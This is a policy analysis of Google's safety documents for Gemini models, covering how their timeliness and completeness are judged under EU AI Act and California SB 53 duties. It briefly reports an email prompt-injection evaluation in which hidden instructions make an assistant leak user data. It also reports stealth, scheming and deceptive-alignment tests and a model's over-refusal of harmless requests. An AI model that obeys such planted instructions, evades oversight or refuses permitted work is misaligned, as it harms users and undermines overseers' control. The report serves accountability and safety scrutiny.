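# Google's safety documentation for Gemini models under the EU and Californian transparency laws

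## Google's safety documents for Gemini and the laws that now govern them

Gemini is a family of large AI models developed by Google DeepMind, Google's research division. People use the models through the Gemini app, Google Search and Google's services for programmers. When Google releases a new model, it publishes documents on what the model can do, where it fails and how the company tested its safety.

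At first, Google published these documents because it had promised to. At an international AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). Critics complained in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised documents, and that those it later published were late and contained too little information. Two laws have since taken effect. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

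### The kinds of document

Most readers will see the model card first. Google calls its cards simple, structured overviews of how it designed and evaluated a model. Its index page, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, has 28 entries under Gemini alone. A card describes the model and its intended uses, lists known limitations, gives benchmark results and summarises the safety tests. It is for anyone who wants to use the model or build a product on it. The cards are short. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, covered the first card for that model, which had six pages. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship that Google announced in September 2026, has 14.

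Technical reports are for researchers and cover capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance at length. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares them to academic papers. Google publishes them less often than model cards. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one technical report per model family, and for the 2.5 series only after the models had become generally available. The report on that series is several times as long as a model card, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* links to page 41 of it.

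In November 2025 Google added a longer kind of safety document. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has 25 numbered pages, all on whether one model could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyber attack. Its successor, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also covers the safeguards around the model, the risk that people lose control of it, and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, put the report's length at 217 pages and warned that the detail was probably for "diehards (and members of technical staff) only". Because Google has changed the title from one model to the next, both documents are called "full safety reports" here.

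The full safety report and the model card overlap by design. On its safety page, Google DeepMind directs readers to the safety reports for full evaluation results and to the model cards for a summary. Before November 2025, Google put severe-risk results, including scores on its cybersecurity challenges, in the model cards. If a model has no full safety report, its card may still be the only public account of those tests.

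The training-content summary has a different origin and audience. The AI Act requires it, and providers complete it using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the template is meant to set a common minimum of public information about training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the summary should help people with rights to exercise over the data, especially under copyright and data protection law. A novelist who suspects that Google trained Gemini on her books would consult this summary and find little of use in a full safety report. One summary can cover several models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose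 AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and refers the reader to each model card for details of individual models.

Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the regulator, the AI Office, a Safety and Security Model Report. Despite its similar name, that report is separate from the public report on Argon.

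### The Frontier Safety Framework

Much of the vocabulary in the cards and full safety reports comes from the Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), Google DeepMind's published rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. The current version, 3.1 (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), covers four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint domain for machine-learning research and misalignment. Google gives the last two their own domain because a model that speeds up AI research, or pursues goals its developers did not intend, could weaken society's ability to manage every other AI risk.

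For each domain, Google identifies how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. It calls this minimum a critical capability level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Version 3.1 has five CCLs.

| Domain | Critical capability level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
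| Cyber | Uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result |
| Machine-learning research | Acceleration level 1 | Have sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate |
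| Machine-learning research | Automation level 1 | Fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment. The tests, which the company calls early warning evaluations, range from multiple-choice questions in biology to simulated break-ins. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Google may deploy a model that reaches none of the levels. If a model reaches a critical capability level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and support its conclusion with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

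Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the level before the next round of tests. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older test, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tried it on 13 newer challenges, which simulate an attack from beginning to end. It completed none, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. When the evidence is inconclusive, Google records that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level, and applies safeguards accordingly.

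Google has published four versions of the Framework:

- **Version 1.0 (17 May 2024)** introduced critical capability levels.
- **Version 2.0 (4 February 2025)** dealt with misuse and with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.
- **Version 3.0 (22 September 2025)** added the level for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) presented as one of the key updates.
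- **Version 3.1 (17 April 2026)** added tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm, for CBRN and for misalignment.

These revisions make the documents harder to compare than their shared terms suggest. Under version 2.0 of the Framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the CBRN alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google assessed under version 3.0, did not, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and no worse on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google says it had recalibrated the Framework to focus on the extra harm that might follow in the real world, rather than on what a model can do in isolation. That may well be an improvement, but it means that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold partly because the criteria had changed, and not only because the model was different.

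Google changed its misalignment level in a similar way. It tested Gemini 3 Pro against a critical capability level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company could not rule out their undermining human control. Version 3.1 of the Framework uses almost the same wording to define a tracked capability level, which is one rank lower. Anyone comparing the two full safety reports therefore has to check which version of the Framework Google was applying, as well as whether the model reached a level.

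The Framework does not commit Google to publishing a report on every model. Google says in the disclosure section that it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and that it may consider telling other outside organisations.

### The legal dates

The duties arrived in stages, and the EU's powers to enforce its rules came a year after the rules themselves.

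- **2 August 2025:** the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out, models released from that day must comply at once, while providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect. A developer must now publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.
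- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission gains its enforcement powers. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Google's revenue is far above that threshold. The table below is based on the assumption that its flagship models also exceed the computing threshold.

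| Model | First available to outsiders | Framework version at the time | EU duties at release | SB 53 at release | EU enforcement at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 2.0 | Not yet (due by August 2027) | Not in force | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | In force | Not in force | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | In force | In force | None |
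| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 3.1 | In force | In force | In force |

Each of the four models came out under a different set of rules. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pressure came from its own promises and from critics. Gemini 3 Pro, the first model with a full safety report, came out before California's SB 53 took effect. The EU duties already applied, but the Commission would not be able to enforce them for more than another eight months. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first of the four released under SB 53. Only Argon came out when both laws were in force and regulators in both the EU and California could enforce them.

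### What "complete" and "timely" mean

A safety document is legally complete if it contains every item that the EU rules or SB 53 oblige Google to publish. It can also be judged against Google's past practice, in which case it is complete if it discloses at least as much as Google's earlier reports did. A document can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

The legal standard alone would be too easy to meet in places. According to The National Law Review, every developer's transparency report must give the model's release date, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer, all of which would fit on a single page. Google had already gone much further in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, which gave the number of people in its manipulation study (610) and the number of attempts the model had at each cybersecurity challenge (75). A later report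 that gave the scores without figures of this kind could still satisfy the law, but readers would learn less from it.

A long document does not necessarily meet either standard. After reading the 217 pages on Argon, thezvi complained of scores with no indication of what they meant, and of comparisons that switched between older Gemini models so that Argon always came out ahead. That is one reader's judgement, but it is a good reason to look for particular items rather than count pages.

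A document is timely if Google publishes it by the first day anyone outside the company can use the model. This test is stricter than the one Google set itself in May 2025, when it tied the technical report to general availability, which can come well after the public has started using a preview. But it matches the current definition of external deployment in the Framework's glossary, which covers any release to entities outside Google, including small private releases to particular organisations.

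Google's index of model cards lists one date for each card, which is when Google either published or last updated it. That date is therefore not enough on its own to establish when a card first appeared. For example, the index lists 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Kahn and Nolan wrote about a card for that model on 17 April.

The choice of starting date matters most for Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026. A group of trusted cyber defenders got access first, with paying customers to follow, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's index dates the model card 13 October, the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model card is therefore dated thirteen days after the defenders first got access. Counting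 from the wider release would shorten the gap, but the defenders were also outside Google and were already using the model.

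## The missing and late documents of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety document. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), claimed state-of-the-art results on many benchmarks and first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, but did not mention safety. Developers could use the model immediately in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app.

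The missing information came out in pieces over the next five months. The dates below come from Google's documents, Fortune's reporting and the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a case against the company by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | Days since public access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental |
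| 2 April | 8 | A Google spokesperson says safety documents are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini calls the release "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a mention of outside testers to the card |
| Second half of June | 83 or more | Google publishes a technical report on the 2.5 series |
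| 29 August | 157 | Google says the UK's AI Security Institute tested Gemini 2.5 |

### The "experimental" explanation

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted a Google spokesperson who said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and would publish more safety information. A day later, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the model an experimental release.

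Kavukcuoglu had already called the model experimental at launch, when he asked for feedback and said that pricing for heavier use would follow. But Google had released it to the general public, free of charge according to PauseAI. Publishing less would have been reasonable if only a few invited testers had been using the prototype.

The model also seems to have changed very little when Google changed its label from "experimental" to "preview". In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Google filled the benchmark table with scores from the experimental version of 25 March. It evidently thought the two versions were close enough for one set of results to describe both. By the same reasoning, Google could have published any safety results it held in March without waiting for the preview.

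### What Google had promised

Critics accused Google of breaking three sets of voluntary promises. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, made the accusation within days and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Nolan and Kahn added the second set, a G7 code of conduct. The clauses on publication are as follows.

| Promise | What Google agreed to publish | Models covered | Deadline in the clause |
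|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope" | Models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | None |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | "Advanced AI systems" | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The same items, plus "public transparency" on how the company assesses and manages risk | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | None for individual models |

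The White House commitments were the most specific about content. A report should cover safety evaluations (including tests for dangerous capabilities, where publishing them would be responsible), significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) also commits the companies to adversarial testing, partly by independent experts, for all major public releases of the models in scope.

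Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within that scope. Google could have tried to argue otherwise, because its own April comparison showed the model behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software (63.8% against 70.3%), and behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (52.9% against 62.5%). But the clause includes the word "overall", and Google had just advertised the model as the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

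The "experimental" label does not help Google much here either. The White House clause applies to significant public releases, and this was one. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) refers to "deploying" a model without defining the word, which leaves a little room for argument, but it makes no exception for experiments and defines frontier AI only by what a model can do.

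The critics' case on timing was weaker than their language suggested. None of the three clauses sets a date for a report on a particular model. The Seoul text sets a publication deadline only for a safety framework, due by the next summit in France, and Google had published its Framework well before then. Read literally, the promises allowed Google to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks or three months after release. That reading makes them nearly useless to anyone who wants to know about a model before using it, but the drafting is partly at fault. PauseAI criticises Google severely in its paper, but accuses it only of violating the spirit of the Seoul commitment on assessing risk before deployment.

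The paper also alleges an explicit breach of the eighth Seoul commitment, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess the risks of their models. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute or its American counterpart had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company did not answer. The commitment's wording would have allowed it to reply "not at all". The commitment on public transparency exempts some commercially sensitive details from disclosure, but the eighth does not. Google's best defence is that the eighth commitment can be read as requiring a general account of how outsiders take part, not a list of who tested each model. The charge is still stronger than the one about lateness, because Google withheld information it could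 have given in one sentence.

### The model card of 16 April

Most of the card described the model's capabilities. Google compared the model with five rivals on 12 benchmarks, included a general paragraph on training data, and warned that the model might hallucinate or reason poorly about cause and effect.

The safety results were five automated scores, each given as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content policies fell by 3.6% for text, by 2.1% across several languages and by 4.2% in responses to images. The new model followed instructions 12.6% better, and the tone of its refusals improved by 5.7%. Google did not give the older model's rates, so a reader could not tell whether the new one violated the policies in 1% of tests or in 30%. The main safety limitations Google listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy"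 when it did.

The card covered severe risks in one line, which listed evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the completed tests. Google did not give the results or say whether the model had reached an alert threshold or a critical capability level. It also did not initially mention outside testers. PauseAI reports that Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April, without saying who they were.

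Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager" and said it reflected a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan report his suggestion that Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had access. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

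Google's later publications give some support to both of Bankston's explanations. Its plan to hold back the technical report until general availability is close to the policy he suspected. There is also reason to doubt that all the testing was complete in March. In its statement of 2 April, Google said it had carried out development and assurance evaluations before release. Assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the team that builds the model, and are separate from the Framework's tests for severe risks.

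Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained to Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Her comparison is too harsh if she meant that Google ran no safety tests before launch, since the company says it did. But it fairly describes the public's position, because the public could not verify any of that testing at the time.

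### The June report

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the series, was much more complete. The difference is clearest when both documents are compared with the list of contents that Google had accepted at the White House two years earlier.

| Item in the White House commitments | Model card, 16 April | Technical report, June |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | One mention, no results | Results in four risk domains |
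| Limits on performance | General warnings | Weak points in particular tests, such as long-term planning |
| Bias | Nothing | More unfounded inferences about people with lighter skin in images |
| Adversarial testing | Human and automated testing mentioned, no results | Success rates of automated attacks, and findings from outside testers |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical capability levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google tried it on 48 new hacking challenges, each up to 50 times, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones, which Google had set at the level of an experienced security professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. It began to test cyber capabilities more often and to speed up its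 work on safeguards.

In the other domains the results were less worrying:

- **Biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model gave accurate and detailed technical answers, some of them potentially actionable, but did not consistently get a user past the key bottlenecks. Google ran no open-ended tests of its own on chemical risks and left those to outside testers.
- **Machine-learning research:** on five research tasks that take a person several hours, the model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. The alert threshold was above human performance, because Google expected tasks of this kind to be especially easy for AI.
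- **Deceptive alignment:** the model passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation well enough to act on it.

The cyber result is the strongest argument that the delay mattered. A publicly available model had come close enough to a dangerous level of cyber capability for Google to draw up a response plan, and the public learned this about twelve weeks after release at the earliest. However, Google does not say when the model crossed the alert threshold. Its tests covered versions up to 06-17, so a version later than the March release may have triggered the alert.

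In the April card, Google reported that the model committed fewer policy violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro when responding to images, but in June it reported 1.8% more. Google's reviewers found none of the violations egregious, and the two figures come from different versions of the model. Still, anyone who relied on the card would have believed the model was improving on a measure where Google later found it slightly worse.

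The report gave the first account of the outside testing. Google had paid several unnamed groups to test the model for a number of weeks using their own methods. They found that its ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deception, was similar to that of other models. The chemical and biological testers got detailed and often accurate answers, but judged the steps too general to enable an attacker. The groups tested the version labelled 05-06, not the final version. Google labels versions by date (the March version was 03-25), so this one came about six weeks after the public release. Neither the April card nor the June report establishes that anyone outside Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks before 25 March.

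The smaller Flash models got less scrutiny. Google's outside testing programme concentrates on the most capable models, and at the time of the report it had not covered Gemini 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Flash. Yet 2.0 Flash had one of the worst results in the report. Google simulated an attacker who hides instructions in an email to make a Gemini assistant send the user's private data to the attacker when asked to summarise the message. The best attack of one type, which used role-play and similar tricks, succeeded against 2.0 Flash in 98.4% of 500 scenarios, compared with 53.6% for 2.5 Flash and 30.8% for 2.5 Pro. This result would have been useful to anyone building an email assistant on 2.0 Flash, but Google already counted the model among its "earlier" ones when the report appeared.

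### Whether Google kept its own schedule

Google kept its promise to publish one technical report per model family after general availability. The long report came months after the public first got access to the model, but at most weeks after the full release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrote that it appeared in late June, months after the full version of the model. That gap cannot be right, because Google was still describing the model as experimental in March and as a preview in May, and the report covers test results up to version 06-17.

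The schedule was easy to keep because Google had tied it to general availability, which meant the public could use a new model for an entire preview period before seeing any results on severe risks. Google also used the term "model family" broadly. The June report covered Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite along with the 2.5 models, so users of the 2.0 models had to wait for a report timed to the 2.5 release.

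Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The results that such a report would have contained appeared two months later as a chapter of the technical report. Google's researchers published papers in 2025 on how they test for cyber attacks and stealth, which might count under a generous reading. But if the promise meant regular, stand-alone reports on Gemini models, Google had not kept it by the end of the summer. The first document that clearly fits that description is the November report on Gemini 3 Pro, published seven months after the promise.

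To improve on this record with later models, Google would have to publish the first safety document less than 22 days after release and the first results on severe risks in less than about twelve weeks.

### The lawmakers' letter

The dispute continued after the June report. In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan, they also objected that the original card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race to deploy powerful AI if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

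The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluation reports on a set timetable for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

The first two requests would close the gaps in the Seoul text that had made it hard to prove that Google's documentation was late. If deployment begins with public access, Google can't postpone documentation by labelling a model "experimental", and a fixed timetable would set the deadline that the text lacks.

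The third request got a partial answer. Google told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its Seoul commitments. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to disclose in April. It still did not name the other testers or say when the institute had done its work. PauseAI complained that none of Google's reports up to June stated whether governments had been involved. That is not quite true of the current technical report, in which Google says that it engages outside groups "including domain experts and a government body" when a model is much more capable than the last. But that sentence describes Google's general practice, and in the passage on Gemini 2.5 Pro the company mentions only civil society and commercial organisations.

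### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the 2.5 series built for longer reasoning, on 1 August 2025. It was the company's last release before the EU duties began, and it was relevant to another of Bankston's concerns. When Google said in April that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", he warned on X, as Kahn and Nolan reported, that versions adapted from a base model can behave very differently from it. He feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for them.

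He was right about the first point. In June, Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold only for cyber attacks, and had judged that models developed before its next round of tests were unlikely to reach the other critical levels. Deep Think, released weeks later, crossed the CBRN alert threshold, a change that a user relying on the family's technical report would have missed.

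Google gave Deep Think its own model card and reported the severe-risk results there, although the family's one technical report had already appeared, so his fear about publication did not come true in this case. The April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had contained no such results. Google had therefore begun to include more in its model cards before the EU's rules applied to new Gemini models.

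## What Google must publish when it releases a model

Until August 2025, critics could judge Google's safety documents only against the company's own promises. Two laws now set a minimum for what it must publish. California's SB 53 requires Google to publish a summary of its severe-risk tests by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires it to publish a description of the training data, but most of the information the EU requires on severe risks goes to the AI Office in confidence.

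### California's transparency report

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The requirement is now part of California's business code, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces it in full.

Every frontier developer must give its website address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any restrictions or conditions that apply generally to its use. A large frontier developer such as Google must also summarise:

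- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its published safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took with this model to meet the framework's requirements.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

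SB 53 does not define "summary" or set a minimum length for one. In its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not require it. Google would therefore not have to publish scores, sample sizes or the number of attempts a model had at each test.

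If the rule had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, the model card of 16 April 2025 would have been late. It would also have been incomplete, because it gave no results from the Framework evaluations. Google later added a reference to outside testers, but that might not have been enough either, since it didn't indicate how much testing they had done. Google could, however, have filled the main gap by stating truthfully that the model had reached no critical capability level, without disclosing that it had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks.

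Google can publish the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", instead of writing a separate transparency report. The law lists the basic items and the risk summaries in separate paragraphs, and its wording appears to let Google put the basic items in a model card and the risk summaries in a full safety report. Both documents would then have to be online by the time Google deployed the model. A model card that leaves out the results of the risk assessments does not meet the duty on its own.

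### When the duty arises

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines the terms that determine when Google must publish a transparency report.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. If the first run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. The definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one,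 so it is unclear whether any of the larger model's computing counts towards the smaller model's total.

A developer **deploys** a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so Google can send an unreleased model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing without first publishing a report. Internal use does not count either, because no third party has access.

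This definition would make it hard for Google to repeat its 2025 explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental". The model was released so widely that evaluation was hardly the primary purpose, even if Google could have argued that the public was helping to evaluate it. California's definition can apply even before public release, which was the test the British lawmakers had proposed, because giving a single outside company access is enough.

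Limited releases are harder to classify. Trusted cyber defenders got Gemini 4 Argon first. Google had deployed the model on the day they got access if they were using it to protect their systems, but not if they were mainly testing it for Google.

SB 53 does not define "**substantially modified**", but it requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Google therefore chooses the criterion, although the state can penalise it for not following its own framework. Google's rule for repeating a full risk assessment is a separate criterion, because a model could change enough for the public to need new information even if Google saw no reason to repeat every test.

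Gemini 3.1 Pro could count as a new model or as a modified version of Gemini 3 Pro, and the new version number does not determine which. Google's criterion would matter only if it counts as a modified version.

### Why outsiders cannot check the computing threshold

Whether Google had to publish a report on a particular Gemini model depends on how much computing went into training it. SB 53 does not require developers to publish that figure, in the transparency report or anywhere else. If Google does not disclose it, outsiders can only estimate it.

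The amount of computing depends partly on the size of the model and the amount of data, but the public documents need not give either precisely. The EU's training-content summary covers the data, but the provider only has to choose from three broad ranges. For text, the highest range is "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would cover both 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion. The later stages of training also count towards California's total, which adds to the uncertainty.

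A model can exceed the EU's computing threshold without being covered by California's SB 53. The AI Act's safety rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET names Gemini 1.5 Pro as one such model. California's threshold is ten times as high, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's safety rules but not SB 53.

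The missing figure matters most when Google publishes nothing or leaves the risk summaries out of a model card. An outsider cannot tell whether the model was below the threshold, whether it was an update that did not meet Google's criterion for a substantial modification, or whether Google broke the law. It is reasonable to assume that the law applies to the flagship models, but it is unclear whether it applies to the smaller ones.

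California may narrow this gap. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the department's first recommendations. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

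### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This rule gives readers limited protection, because Google can leave relevant information out of a summary without redacting anything. If it left out a test score because the score was commercially sensitive, it would probably not have to mention the omission, since the law does not require it to publish the score.

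The ban on false statements extends beyond transparency reports and also covers blog posts and comments to journalists. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its safety framework. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

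The ban could also make very short summaries somewhat riskier legally. If a developer reported that a model had reached no critical level, but left out strong evidence that it was about to, California could argue that the summary was misleading. The developer could reply that the statement was true and that the law requires only a summary. The text of the law does not resolve this dispute. The ban may even give a cautious company a reason to publish less, since it might have to defend every additional claim.

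A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can bring a case, so a user or campaign group cannot sue Google under these provisions for publishing late. The law does not specify whether a report published 30 days late counts as one violation or 30.

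The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had lowered SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without those audits, the state will often depend on people inside the company to find out whether a published summary is accurate. The bill protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law and report it to the attorney general.

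### The EU's training-content summary

The AI Act's main public requirement is a summary of the content used to train a model, from the first large training run to the final adjustments. SB 53 does not cover this subject. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. The European Commission expects the summary to be easy to find on the provider's website and available wherever the provider distributes the model.

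This is the most prescriptive of the public duties. Providers must fill in a template that demands different amounts of detail for different sources:

| Source of training data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
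| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites | The crawlers it used, how they behaved, when they collected data, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users | Whether it used their conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services |
| Output of other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced it; some information about any others |

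A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text or images, that the provider used. The provider must also explain how it respected website owners' objections to data mining and how it removed illegal content.

A novelist who suspects that Google used her books would get only a partial answer from the summary. If the books were in a large public dataset, she could follow the summary's link to it and look for them. If Google had copied them from a website, the summary would list the site's domain only if it was in the top 10%. If her publisher had licensed them, the summary would show only that Google had licences for text. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

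The Commission chose these limits to protect trade secrets. It also reasoned that the AI Act requires only a summary, which need not identify individual works. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book was in the training data.

If a provider trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. It can reuse one summary for several models if their entries would be identical.

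The later deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also applies to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think if Google placed that model on the EU market on the day of its release, which was one day before the rules began to apply. A provider of an older model may leave out information that it cannot find despite its best efforts, or that would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but it must identify and justify the gaps.

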